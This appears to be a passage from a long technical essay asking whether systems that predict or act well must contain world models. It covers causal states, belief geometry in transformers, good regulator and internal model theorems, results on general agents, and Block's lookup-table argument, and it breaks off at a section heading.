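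### Where the proof stops

A simulator that keeps a complete list of past inputs satisfies the theorem trivially, because each history has its own stored state and no two are merged. The theorem becomes informative when memory is limited. The lamp has 1,024 ten-step histories, but a simulator with three bits of memory has only eight possible states, so it has to merge many histories, and it can match every output only if the ones it merges are equivalent.

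The proof does not apply to a simulator that receives the whole history at once, because such a simulator has no stored state from the previous step. An ordinary transformer works this way, and shallow ones can work out the state of some processes without stepping through the earlier states. The conclusion is also weaker if the simulator only has to match sequences up to a certain length. For example, on every sequence of up to 999 steps, the two-state toggle matches the lamp that burns out, although that lamp has 1,001 classes.

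Nor does the proof say much about simulators that are nearly right. A wrong merge guarantees an error after either u followed by w or v followed by w, but if both sequences are rare, an average score will hardly show it. (Vafa and colleagues build tests of sequence models around such pairs of histories.)

Even a perfect match doesn't reveal how the process is built. Suppose one box contains a lamp with a single relay that flips on each press. Another contains a lamp with a toothed wheel that moves on each press to the next of four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Metal contacts at positions 1 and 3 complete the circuit. Both lamps have the same two-state minimal machine. If somebody cuts the contact at position 3, the wheel lamp lights only on every fourth press. Nothing in the relay lamp corresponds to that damage, and a toggle that perfectly simulates the intact wheel lamp can't represent it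 either.

The answer changes if the simulator must also handle cutting the contact as an input. Positions 1 and 3 are then no longer equivalent, because cutting the contact at 3 darkens the lamp in position 3 but leaves it lit in position 1. Positions 0 and 2 also give different outputs one press after the cut. The process now has eight classes, because each of the four positions can have the contact intact or cut. A matching machine must represent as much of the mechanism as the permitted inputs can expose, but it need not represent more.

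### Causal states of random processes

A random process has no single right output, so a simulator has to match probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) develop a theory for this case in *Computational Mechanics*. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the process's ε-machine. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes the ε-machine as the deterministic finite-state machine of computation theory with probabilities added. The next symbol is random, but the current causal state and that symbol together determine the next causal state (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025), much as the class and the input do for the lamp.

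In a counterpart of the mapping result, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past must divide histories at least as finely as the causal states do, except perhaps for histories whose total probability is zero. The proof uses the fact that mixing different distributions raises uncertainty. Suppose a stored state covers two equally likely histories, one always followed by a 1 and the other always by a 0. The best forecast from that state is 50:50, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, while a predictor that kept the histories separate would have none.

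Of all the sets of states that predict optimally, the causal states also hold the least information about the past on average. They are the only set that does so, apart from differences in labels and in how histories of probability zero are assigned. If people press the lamp's button at random, storing "odd" or "even" takes one bit in the long run, while storing the position of the wheel takes two bits and predicts no better.

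These results apply to predicting futures of every length, the hardest version of the task. A simulator that only has to forecast a few steps ahead can merge causal states whose predictions differ only after those steps. The theorems also assume discrete symbols and time steps, statistics that don't change over time, and predictions made only from the process's own past.

The name "causal state" can mislead. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causation in a sense that is "the weakest one can use mathematically", in which one kind of event regularly follows another. Their definition depends only on the probabilities of what an observer sees, which is layer 1 of the hierarchy that Bareinboim and colleagues describe. It therefore can't distinguish one coin influencing another from a hidden coin influencing both.

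### An observer's belief, updated by Bayes' rule

In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random, and each step produces a visible symbol whose probability depends on that state. Suppose someone out of sight presses the lamp's button with probability 0.1 at each step, and a faulty sensor then reports "lit" or "dark" and is right 80 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the sensor can't know whether the lamp is lit. The best summary of the readings is a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

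Bayes' rule says how a new symbol x changes the belief:

η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the process, starting from one hidden state, produces x and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

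With no information, the observer gives the lamp a 50 percent chance of being lit, and a first reading of "lit" raises this to 80 percent. The update for another reading of "lit" goes as follows:

- Allowing for a possible press, the chance that the lamp is lit before the new reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- The chance that it is lit and the sensor says so is 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592. The chance that it is dark and the sensor wrongly says "lit" is 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052.
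- The new belief is 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.052), or about 0.92.

If the readings are "lit" and then "dark", the belief ends at 0.42, while "dark" and then "lit" gives 0.58, so the order of the readings matters as well as their counts. Longer sequences keep producing new values, and each value is a separate causal state because it gives a different forecast of the next reading. A predictor can therefore need infinitely many states even when the process has only two hidden states.

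Each belief can be plotted as a point, on a line if there are two hidden states and in a triangle if there are three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that all possible sequences lead to can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### Belief geometry in small transformers

No theorem of this kind requires a transformer to represent beliefs, since it has access to its whole input at once. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that transformers would do so anyway. Two beliefs may give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones, so a network that discarded the difference early could predict those later symbols less accurately.

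The main test used a process called Mess3, which resembles the lamp with the faulty sensor but has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal in the triangle.

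Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 activations per token at each layer, only to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols. They calculated the correct belief for every input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of final-layer activations that best approximated it. The activations reproduced the fractal on a plane within the 64-dimensional space, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

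A regression with 64 numbers to combine might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. The regression was still accurate when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which left the fractal intact, the regression put every input at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

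In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so the process can't show that the network represents more than its next forecast. To test whether it does, Shai and colleagues used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities of the second, but the two together determine the third symbol. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol.

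They then compared distances between pairs of beliefs with distances between the network's representations of them. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the represented distances, while distances between next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31 percent. No single layer contained the whole geometry, but the activations of all layers together did. This makes sense because by the final layer the network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

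Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing belief states linearly. So perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation of belief states, though experiments have found that ordinary training produces one.

### Beliefs without a carried state

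*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs about Mess3. The transformer first combines information from different tokens in its attention step, then processes each token's activations separately.

They found that attention adds up separate corrections to the estimate, one for each past symbol. Each correction is the amount that symbol would justify alone, reduced according to how far back the symbol is. In a version of Mess3 with a 15 percent chance of moving to each other state, the theory predicts that a symbol's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 per step, and the network's attention weights closely matched this.

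Such a sum is only an approximation. After the lamp's sensor reads "lit" twice, adding separate corrections of 0.24 and 0.30 to the starting belief of 0.5 gives 1.04, which is too high for a probability, while Bayes' rule gives 0.92. In the transformers, too, the activations formed the wrong fractal after attention, and the next step corrected its shape.

Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted when this method would fail. If the hidden state changes so often that the fading factor is negative, a symbol's influence should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with one attention head did worse on such a process, and a second head acting in the opposite direction solved the problem.

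This network computes the predictive state afresh at each step from all the symbols so far, as the counter does for the lamp. It does not use the state it represented at step 9 to compute the one at step 10. The process's rule of change still affects the weights, by determining how quickly old evidence loses influence. The theory matched the activations best when the symbols were moderately informative about the hidden state.

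### Belief geometry in large language models

Small networks trained on a single process may be a special case. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested six openly available language models without training them further. They gave each language model 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

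After that point, linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, versus very low values for shuffled or random beliefs. For two of the four families of processes, the activations held information about the belief that the next-letter probabilities lacked. But the R² values are high partly because it is easy to fit a few numbers from thousands of activations. In a related test, sequences with no memory or only one letter of memory also gave surprisingly good fits for most families. The full processes gave better fits in most cases, by margins that varied as the theory predicted.

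Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in a model's activations with a different one. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not shift them towards that target. The belief includes the next-letter probabilities, which may account for the whole effect on the output. Whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions is unresolved. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports similar steering in transformers that track two coupled processes, where changing the activations could shift individual beliefs.

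The language models were also far from matching every output. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues examine most closely, predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last 4 to 11 letters. The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, so the result may not hold for hidden Markov models in general.

### Why a predictive state is not a mechanism

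Shai and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The belief experiments support part of this claim, because the networks represent what the past implies about the future beyond the next symbol. But, as with the recorded coin tosses, two mechanisms that produce the same sequences with the same probabilities also produce the same training data, so the trained network cannot depend on which mechanism produced that data.

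The regression can't reveal the mechanism either. Suppose the faulty sensor watches the wheel lamp, and nobody knows where the wheel started. The readings never make position 0 more likely than position 2, or position 1 more likely than position 3. The belief in each position is therefore always half the belief in its lamp state, "dark" or "lit", so halving any weighted sum of activations that recovers the two-state belief also recovers the four-position one. The regression would fit perfectly whether a researcher assumed a wheel or a relay.

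Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they explain their results by the predictions about the future that all these models share. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) illustrates how little these predictions can reveal about the physical mechanism behind the data. It reports that networks trained on next-token prediction represent beliefs over compact "quantum" models of their data, in cases where no finite classical circuit would suffice. A classical process with infinitely many hidden states could produce the same sequences, so the representation doesn't show that a quantum device produced them.

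Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that networks find a process's real parts in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five independent processes side by side and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols, which gave no sign that there were five parts. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. During training, the variation in the transformer's activations shrank to about 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered a separate geometry for each part. In other experiments, networks tended to form separate beliefs early in training even when the parts were not fully independent and separating them made predictions worse.

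The network learned real structure that the symbols concealed, but that structure is statistical independence. A single undivided device with the same output probabilities would have produced the same data and the same five geometries.

The predictive state can coincide with the actual state of a process when every difference in the actual state affects what happens next. Shai and colleagues suggest that this is true of board games such as chess and Othello, because each position has its own distribution of future moves. An optimal predictor of the moves would then need to distinguish board positions, though it could make its forecasts by a very different method from the one players use to choose moves.

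## What success at control and at new goals requires

Thermostats and chess players produce actions rather than forecasts. An action can suit the world without describing it, so it is less obvious that a system needs a model of what it acts on to act well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent needs no such model because it can keep consulting the world itself. Several theorems, which use "model" in different senses, seem to prove the opposite. Their strength depends largely on how many goals or conditions the system has to handle.

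### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." In their setup, the system is in some state S, the regulator makes a response R that may depend on S, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes Z as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by the entropy of Z, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

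The proof first shows that all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. If a regulator sometimes made one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always making the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it would not be optimal. The second step is that choosing at random among responses with the same outcome achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator makes exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because a function maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

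The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". It also counts constant functions as models. Suppose a regulator has to keep a room at constant brightness by controlling a shutter between the room and a lamp. If it always closes the shutter, the room is always dark and the entropy of its brightness is zero. This regulator satisfies the theorem, but it does the same thing whether or not the lamp is lit, so it carries no information about the lamp.

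Even when the responses do differ, the regulator has no need to work anything out, because Conant and Ashby let it see the system's state directly. John Wentworth addressed both problems in a 2021 blog post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. His version adds these conditions:

- The regulator sees only some evidence X about the state S.
- It has to reduce that evidence to a stored summary M before it learns which of several goals it will have to pursue.
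- The goals are varied enough that any two different beliefs about S call for different responses under at least one of them.
- The regulator is optimal for every goal, and M holds no more information than this requires.

Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the probability distribution of S given X, so two bodies of evidence X produce the same summary M exactly when they justify the same belief about S.

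The lamp with the faulty sensor shows why. Suppose the goal turns out to be making money on a bet that pays 1 if the lamp is lit and costs 6 if it is dark. After two readings of "lit", the probability that the lamp is lit is 0.92, and the bet is worth taking. After one, the probability is 0.8, and the bet is not worth taking. A regulator that stored the same summary in both cases would choose wrongly in one of them, just as a machine that merges histories with different futures would predict wrongly for at least one of those histories.

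Wentworth's result therefore implies that the regulator stores and uses a representation, since M is its only record of the evidence. But M could encode the belief in any way, and it represents the system's state rather than the rules for how that state changes.

### The internal model principle

A related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, does concern rules. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in 1976. It applies to a controller that must completely remove an error despite outside disturbances, and must keep doing so after small changes in the system it controls. Such a controller must use feedback from the error, and its feedback loop must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances.

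Suppose a heater must keep a room at 20 degrees. Without heating, the room would stay at 10, and each unit of power raises the temperature by one degree. A controller that supplies four units of power for every degree of shortfall leaves the room at 18 degrees, because holding it there takes eight units, which the controller supplies only when the room is two degrees too cold. An engineer could instead set the power to a constant ten units to reach 20 degrees, but the temperature would be wrong again as soon as the heater lost some of its strength.

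A third controller stores its current power level and raises it at each step in proportion to the shortfall. The level stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, whatever the strength of the heater. The stored level then follows the same rule as the outside temperature, which is to stay constant. If the outside temperature instead rises and falls daily, this controller always lags behind. To remove the error completely, it would need an internal oscillation with a period of 24 hours.

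The philosopher Imran Thobani objected in 2024 that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle both define "model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. He would require a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The objection seems decisive against the closed shutter, but less so against the third heater controller, which stores a number that depends on the disturbance, changes by the same rule as the disturbance and determines the output. But the internal model principle guarantees only a copy of the rule behind the disturbances. It doesn't require a model of how the room loses heat, and the controller works without one.

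### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues accept that a good regulator's model may be trivial. They redefine what it means to have a model, which lets them prove a theorem that applies to all good regulators. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states in which the agent counts as succeeding. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set R of combined states that the two machines never leave once in it.

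The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

These beliefs always change consistently, in the sense that an ideal reasoner who started with the belief ψ(x), knew how the environment works and saw what the agent's sensors register could adopt the agent's next belief without error, though it might have to forget some details.

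Suppose two separate timers switch lamps A and B at the same moments, once a minute. A starts lit and B starts off, and the goal is that exactly one of them is lit. The set R contains two combinations, "B off, A lit" and "B lit, A off", and each leads to the other. An observer can therefore say that B believes A to be lit whenever B is off, and that B updates this belief correctly every minute. The closed shutter has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always "the lamp is lit or dark". Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as their example of such a trivial model.

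Because this interpretation is guaranteed to exist, it provides no evidence about mechanism. The observer chooses the goal and the set R, and supplies the description of the environment that the agent supposedly models. Virgo and colleagues say that in their theory the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. They still think some interpretations are more worthwhile than others. Interpreting a detective who eliminates suspects one by one is more worthwhile than interpreting a doorstop, because the detective's states depend on the facts of the case in a complicated way.

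### Adapting to changes in the environment

The shutter regulator can succeed with a constant response because it has one goal in one environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must do well after many distribution shifts. They describe an environment by its causal graph and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

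The shifts are interventions that fix a variable or change it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as swapping 0 and 1. A shift can also be a random choice between several interventions, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot practise in the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions, which have zero total volume in the space of possible environments, include those where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average. They assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables that influence the payoff, and that no single policy is best for every distribution of those variables.

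One can extract this information by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Take the two coins, X and Y, which agree 90 percent of the time. Their recorded tosses don't show which coin copies the other. The agent bets on the value of Y and wins 1 if it is right. Let p be the probability that Y is 1 after somebody sets X to 1.

1. Find an intervention that makes the agent bet on 0, such as setting Y to 0.
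2. Mix the two interventions. With probability q, somebody sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone. Otherwise they set Y to 0.
3. A bet on 1 now wins with probability qp, and a bet on 0 wins with probability 1 − qp.
4. Raise q from 0 towards 1 and note where the agent switches its bet. At that point qp = 1/2, so p = 1/(2q).

If X causes Y, the agent switches at q = 0.556, which gives p = 0.9. If Y causes X, the agent keeps betting on 0 until q reaches 1, which gives p = 0.5. Repeating the procedure with X set to 0 shows whether X makes any difference to Y. The questioner learns a causal fact from the agent's bets, without asking it for a probability or a cause.

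An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. With a regret of up to 0.05, a switch at 0.556 shows only that p is between about 0.86 and 0.94. For small regrets, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may not be recoverable at all. If setting X moved the probability of Y only from 0.48 to 0.52, an agent that ignored X would lose at most 0.04, which is within the 0.05 limit.

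This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns passive records. Here the questioner sees decisions that are right under interventions, and those decisions already depend on the interventions' effects. Together, the two results imply that if an agent's training data don't determine which coin copies the other, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. Richens and Everitt say this kind of adaptation contains a hidden causal discovery problem. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

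However, the condition is very demanding because it covers interventions on every variable that influences the payoff, including any the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to reveal less of the causal structure, but their theorem doesn't quantify this.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. After action a, it moves from state s to state s' with probability P_ss'(a), which doesn't change over time. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

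A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

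For these agents, too, the method of recovery depends on either-or choices. Suppose a lamp has an unreliable button that switches it with probability P at each press. The agent's goal is either to press first and then light the lamp at most k times in ten attempts, or to wait first and then light it more than k times in ten. An attempt is a press made while the lamp is dark. The opening action only commits the agent to one alternative and doesn't count as an attempt.

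If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten is 38 percent and the chance of at most three is 65 percent. So an optimal agent waits first when k is 0, 1 or 2, and presses first when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the estimate P = 0.3. In general, the agent switches at the median number of successes, which differs from the number of attempts times P by at most one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

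Each attempt consists of two simple goals, getting to the starting state to take the action and then obtaining the stated result, so ten attempts require a depth of 21. Applied to every transition, the procedure yields estimates whose errors obey

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. These bounds are conservative. Depth 51 allows 25 attempts, so the median rule puts an optimal agent's switch within 1/25, or 0.04, of the true probability. Even a poor agent's choices reveal the probability accurately if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent can achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet the bound at depth 5,001 is only 0.03.

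An agent can satisfy the bound and still ignore rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound is about 0.006 at depth 51 with δ = 0. This is six times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. A model that the theorem guarantees to be accurate on average could therefore omit the transitions that matter most in an emergency.

The theorem also does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every such goal while its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. With the unreliable button, the best way to have the lamp lit at the next step is to press if it is dark and wait if it is lit, whether the button works 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. Probabilities matter when the agent has to weigh one sequence of events against another.

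### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents about goals of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

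| Training steps | Mean error, maximum depth 10 | Mean error, maximum depth 50 | Mean error, maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well, so it apparently only needs an agent to be good on average.

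Each agent learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it, so the experiment can't show that capable agents develop models. It is a fair test of whether choices reveal a model that is known to exist, because the procedure used only the agents' choices. The errors in the bottom row stop shrinking at roughly the level one would expect from errors in the agents' own tables. Ten thousand random steps provide about 100 trials of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. Richens and colleagues did not try the procedure on an agent trained without an explicit model, which would be the more interesting case.

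### Random and partly blind agents

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that may randomize, the failure rate has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, it is about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.012 at depth 5,001.

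The theorem also holds under partial observation, even if all states look the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can press or wait at random, and it will eventually have pressed ten times while the lamp was dark, even though it never knows when the lamp is dark. Random movement is optimal for these goals. Only the first choice, between "at most k" and "more than k", requires any knowledge, and to make it the agent needs to know P.

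This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that observes the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an agent would have to know in less extreme cases, and suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. So the result doesn't show that an agent with poor sensors must learn the hidden workings of its environment to act well on what it sees.

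Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two strings to choose between, are enough. Suppose an optimal agent prefers one successful press to two failures in a row, but prefers one failure to one success. The first choice implies that P is at least (1 − P)², which means P is at least about 0.38. The second implies that P is at most 0.5. More choices of this kind narrow the range, and for optimal agents the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

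### Why new environments require more than new goals

An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probability of each next state after each action. It doesn't need to know how the parts of that state affect one another. Suppose a control panel has a button and two lights, X and Y, which usually come on together after a press. To pursue goals that involve the lights, the agent needs the probability of each combination. These probabilities are the same whether X triggers Y or Y triggers X, as with the coins.

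The difference matters if somebody disconnects X. Y will then stop working properly if X triggers Y, but not if Y triggers X. The agent can't disconnect a light itself, so it could achieve every goal in the original environment without knowing which light triggers the other, but it needs to know this to adapt to the change. Richens and colleagues use an example of this form to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

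The knowledge an agent needs to achieve goals is still partly causal, since the transition probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions. But they cover only interventions the agent can carry out itself.

### From a policy to an internal model

Richens and colleagues say that a general agent "contains" a world model and must have learned one. They define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, and they count an agent as containing one if its policy determines that approximation. They state that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. Their proof therefore doesn't establish that an internal model helps produce the agent's actions.

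Two agents for the lamp with the unreliable button show the difference. The first stores the number 0.3 and calculates which alternative is more likely for each k. The second stores a list with "wait" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "press" for k = 3 to 10. They make the same choices, so the recovery procedure gives 0.3 for both. Changing the first agent's stored number to 0.6 moves its switching point to 6 and changes its answers to all other questions about the button to match, while changing one entry in the second agent's list changes only that answer. The list doesn't contain the number 0.3, which the questioner works out from where the entries change.

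Richens and colleagues also argue that the model must be present in an agent's activations, because its activations determine its actions. This is true only of activations gathered over many goals. When the agent faces the choice for k = 2, its activations only have to determine one action, "wait", which is compatible with many values of P. The recovery procedure runs the agent repeatedly with different goals and combines its choices. A network could therefore satisfy the theorem without satisfying Li and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to be readable from the activations on a given input.

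The number of possible goals provides a better argument for an internal model, though this argument isn't part of the theorem. That number grows extremely fast with depth. Even for a lamp with two states and two actions, there are more than 2^256 ways to write a goal of depth two, so no physical agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that can handle all of them must calculate its answers from something more compact, and transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But the proof uses only a small selection of goals, and an agent could store those answers in a list. Even an agent that calculates its answers need not represent the probabilities separately from the choices it bases on them.

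The theorem implies that, whatever an agent's design, its training must supply enough information to determine the transition probabilities to the stated accuracy. If the environment is too complex for anyone to learn them that well, no agent can have the corresponding guarantee of success. The theorem also provides more than Virgo and colleagues' does, because a questioner who knows only the possible states and actions can recover the true probabilities from the agent. However, having an accurate model doesn't guarantee success. An agent may plan badly with its model and fail at its goals, and the procedure may then recover little of what the agent represents.

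## Lookup tables, shortcuts and heuristics that give the right outputs

A simulator can give the right outputs without stepping through the process's states. It can use a lookup table, which stores one answer for each possible input, or a shortcut, which computes the output in far fewer sequential steps than the process takes. It can also combine many heuristics, rules that are each right on part of the inputs, to cover most of them. These mechanisms differ greatly in how much memory and computation they need and in which inputs they fail on.

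### How large a table has to be

A table that gives the lamp's state after exactly 20 steps needs 2^20 entries, about a million, which fits on a phone. For 100 steps it needs about 1.3 × 10^30. At one carbon atom per entry, that table would weigh about 25 tonnes, and a table for 200 steps would need more atoms than the Earth contains. The toggle needs only one bit for any number of steps.

A longer table can also treat interventions as inputs, as the ten-step table with 1.4 million rows does, so answering perfectly about a finite list of interventions doesn't logically require an internal model. With four options at each step (press, pause, force the lamp on, force it off), a 20-step table needs about 1.1 trillion entries.

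The table is hard to adapt to a change that it doesn't list. Suppose the button jams at step 7, so a press then does nothing. An engineer can adapt the toggle by making it skip that update. In the 20-step table, the engineer has to reverse all 524,288 entries that include a press at step 7, which is half the table, because no single part of it corresponds to the effect of that press.

### Block's conversation machine

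*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, uses a giant lookup table to attack the idea that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. Block argued against a refined version of the test, under which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

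Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that is short enough to type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often describe this thought experiment, known as "Blockhead", as a knockdown objection to the Turing test.

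Block extends the argument beyond typing. An intelligent being could have eyes that send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a movement for each, which would give a robot every behavioural capacity a person has.

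Block's question is about intelligence, which is different from having an internal model. He also imagines a computer that mimics a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. That computer would have an extremely detailed model of the process it simulates, yet Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent either. Whether or not one accepts the toaster remark, his argument supports the same conclusion about simulators as the example of the lamp's table, that outputs over a finite set of inputs don't entail a particular mechanism.

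### The objection that nobody could build the table

Block considers the objection that his table is impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10^1,500 possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

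McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrives at a much larger number. He limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still counts about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages at each turn. For about 50 exchanges, he puts the table at about 10^17,500 entries, though his figures multiply to more than 10^18,000. Either total far exceeds the number of cubic Planck lengths in the observable universe, which is about 2 × 10^185, even though that unit is far smaller than any known particle.

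Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply about a definition, but it is much less useful for understanding how an actual system works. A real machine that can hold a good hour-long conversation with any judge is not looking up whole conversations. But it could be using shortcuts or heuristics, so ruling out a complete table doesn't establish that it has an internal model. The objection also doesn't apply when there are few inputs, as with the 20-step lamp.

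Block argues that the behavioural definition can't be saved by adding that the system must not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task, because this concedes the point at issue by placing a condition on internal processing. Likewise, requiring a simulator of limited size to produce the right outputs constrains its internals, so this requirement can have consequences for the simulator's mechanism that the outputs alone don't have.

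### The objection that somebody has to fill the table

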